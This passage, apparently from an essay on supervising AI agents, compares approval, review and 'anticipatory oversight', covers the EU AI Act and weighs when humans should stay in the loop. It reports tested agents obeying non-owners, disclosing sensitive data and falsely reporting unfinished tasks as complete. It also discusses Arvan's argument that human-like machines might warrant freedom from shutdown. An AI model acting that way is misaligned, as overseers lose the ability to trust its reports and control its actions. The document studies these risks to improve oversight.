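| Her work | Checks everything, for 40 minutes of every hour | Watches the outbox or reads a weekly summary | Writes the agenda, answers referrals and inspects the week's work |
| The student | She approves each refusal because each has a good reason | She may notice the pattern after he has missed several meetings | The agenda protects his time if she thought of it, and otherwise she adds this after an inspection |
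| The manuscript | She can stop it from leaving | She may see it only after it has gone | The agent must ask before it sends unpublished work |

Approval doesn't protect the student, even though the leader sees every message, because no single refusal shows what is wrong. Anticipatory oversight works better for the manuscript, mainly because it again requires approval for one kind of action. For the student, its advantage over a weekly summary is smaller than it might seem. If the leader didn't think to protect supervision, she still discovers the problem only after he has missed some meetings, as she would with the summary. But she can compare the week's work with the agenda and use the agenda to make the correction last.

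Baum and colleagues describe four ways in which anticipatory oversight can fail. In a specification failure, the leader leaves out something that her role required her to include. In a translation failure, the software can't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow, for example because it reduces "protect supervision" to "accept every meeting with a student". In a compliance failure, the agent doesn't follow the agenda. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares the agent's conduct with the agenda. The leader normally has to answer for a poor agenda or a careless inspection. The provider normally has to answer for failures of translation and compliance, and may also have to answer for a failed inspection if its records are unreadable.

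Compliance failures are a serious problem for present agents. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and reported unfinished tasks as complete. False reports could also make the inspection useless, because a leader who reads only the agent's own account will find nothing to correct. She needs records that the agent doesn't write and cannot change.

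Anticipatory oversight requires software that can represent reasons with their exceptions, keep records that a person can check against the agenda, and put revisions into effect promptly. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents fully meet these requirements. If effective oversight of high-risk agents depends on meeting them, they think people should postpone using such agents until that oversight is possible. Their position on high-risk uses is therefore close to Sharkey's, although they would lift the restriction once the software was good enough.

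Another objection is that a written agenda and a file of inspection reports can create an illusion of control. The leader could copy an agenda from a template, sign a report each Friday and have no influence on the agent. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal makes this easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. An outsider could check whether inspections ever change the agenda, and whether those changes affect what the agent does. Fifty consecutive inspections without a revision would mean either that the agent is performing exceptionally well or that nobody is reading the records.

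The arrangement also takes a lot of time, which the leader's employer has to give her. Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They say it would need more work before it could apply to an institution such as a hospital, or to agents that negotiate with each other.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people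 with the necessary competence.

The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. As adopted in 2024, it comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. A mail agent that answers a researcher's letters would probably not count as high-risk.

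Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, because inspecting an agent's work against the agenda is a form of monitoring and the agenda can include alarms and conditions for stopping the agent. This is reasonable as long as the agent's mistakes come to light in time. But the Act also expects people to be able to reverse an output, and an inspection on Friday can't reverse a disclosure on Tuesday. This is one reason they want anticipatory oversight to complement intervention, not replace it. They leave open whether an organisation that writes its own agenda might modify the system enough to take on a provider's legal duties.

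### Whether better machines would still need supervision

These arrangements are for machines that fall short of full moral agency, but Arvan (2022) argues in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* that richer moral agency would create control problems of its own. He considers three ways of building a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level.

An "Inhuman" machine follows moral principles without understanding them as people do. Suppose designers tell it to satisfy people's preferences except those that cause others severe distress, and define distress by signs such as screaming and weeping. The machine might then stop parents from sending a badly behaved child to his room. Human feedback could correct this in tests, but Arvan doubts that the machine would then reliably behave well outside them.

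A "Better-Human" machine understands morality somewhat as people do but lacks faults such as selfishness and weakness of will. Arvan fears that removing some faults would magnify others. A person who concludes that the greater good requires killing many innocent people may be too attached to those around her, or too weak-willed, to do it. A machine without these faults might kill them. Arvan's argument is a useful reply to Malle's suggestion that robots need less empathy because they aren't selfish.

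A "Human-Like" machine has a moral psychology like ours, so it would probably repeat human moral failures. Arvan thinks it would also plausibly be conscious, with interests and a will of its own, and so deserve rights and freedoms similar to ours. People could then no longer stop or rewrite it whenever they liked. The New Control Problem, as he calls it, is to ensure that people and these machines exert a morally appropriate amount of control over each other. He is pessimistic about solving it because Hume and Rawls thought that justice depends on conditions including a rough equality of power, and the machines might be far more capable than people.

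Arvan's examples, some of them from films, show what could go wrong but not how likely it is. His claim about rights is also open to dispute. If Semler is right that moral agency doesn't require subjective experience, engineers might build a machine that judges and acts as well as a good person but has no feelings that supervision could hurt.

Even so, progress beyond functional morality would probably change supervision without ending it, since people have full moral agency and still audit each other's accounts. A machine that made fewer serious mistakes would need less checking, whether or not it was conscious. If it also had interests of its own, its supervisors would need to justify their control to it and let it challenge their decisions, as good employers do with their staff.

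### Deciding by context

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reject both a general ban on artificial moral agents and the idea that every machine should be one. A toaster only has to be safe, but safety isn't enough when a machine could let someone come to harm by doing nothing, has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or faces a conflict between safety and a different value. A care robot programmed to consider only safety would insist that a patient take every tablet, even if the patient had decided to refuse it. In such cases, Formosa and Ryan think the machine may need to make moral judgments itself if leaving them to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

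Formosa and Ryan apply the same reasoning to keeping a human in the loop. A person cannot approve what a self-driving car does in an emergency because there isn't time, but people may want to approve what an autonomous weapon does. Formosa and Ryan don't offer a full account of when people should stay in the loop. Five factors would provide much of one: how serious a mistake could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how quickly the system has to act, how novel the situation is, and how good the system's record is.

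The choice between approval beforehand and inspection afterward depends mostly on how serious a mistake would be and whether it can be undone. If the mail agent books a meeting at a bad time, its owner can move the meeting, so checking a weekly sample is enough. Giving out the sister's address needs approval because nobody can undo it. Mistakes that are serious but reversible fall in between. If a program puts a sick woman too low in the queue, it may do little harm as long as a nurse sees her again within ten minutes, so the hospital might do better to reassess patients frequently than to have someone approve the original ranking.

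When a system has to act quickly, a supervisor can do less at the time, but supervision is no less important. If a self-driving car has half a second to react, people have to supervise it beforehand by testing it, deciding how it should respond and restricting the roads and weather in which it may drive. If they can't make it safe enough this way, its need to react so quickly is a reason not to use it.

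A system needs more supervision in new situations, because its designers' rules and its track record may not cover them. Examples are when a hospital starts to admit children, or when the provider replaces the model, even if the nurse sees the same screen. In both cases, closer supervision for the first few months would be sensible if the staff have time for it.

A good record justifies less supervision only if it is long enough and includes cases like those the system will face. Suppose a program makes 300 decisions without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a record, so we can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 decisions without a serious error. A busy mail agent could reach that number in a few months, but a system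 that makes a few grave decisions a year never will. People should be slow to relax their supervision of those decisions, however well the system has done.

The factors can also conflict. When the suicidal friend writes to the mail agent at two in the morning, a bad reply could be disastrous, which favours approval, but silence could be disastrous too. The owner can prepare for this by telling the agent to send him a crisis line number immediately and keep ringing her phone until she answers.
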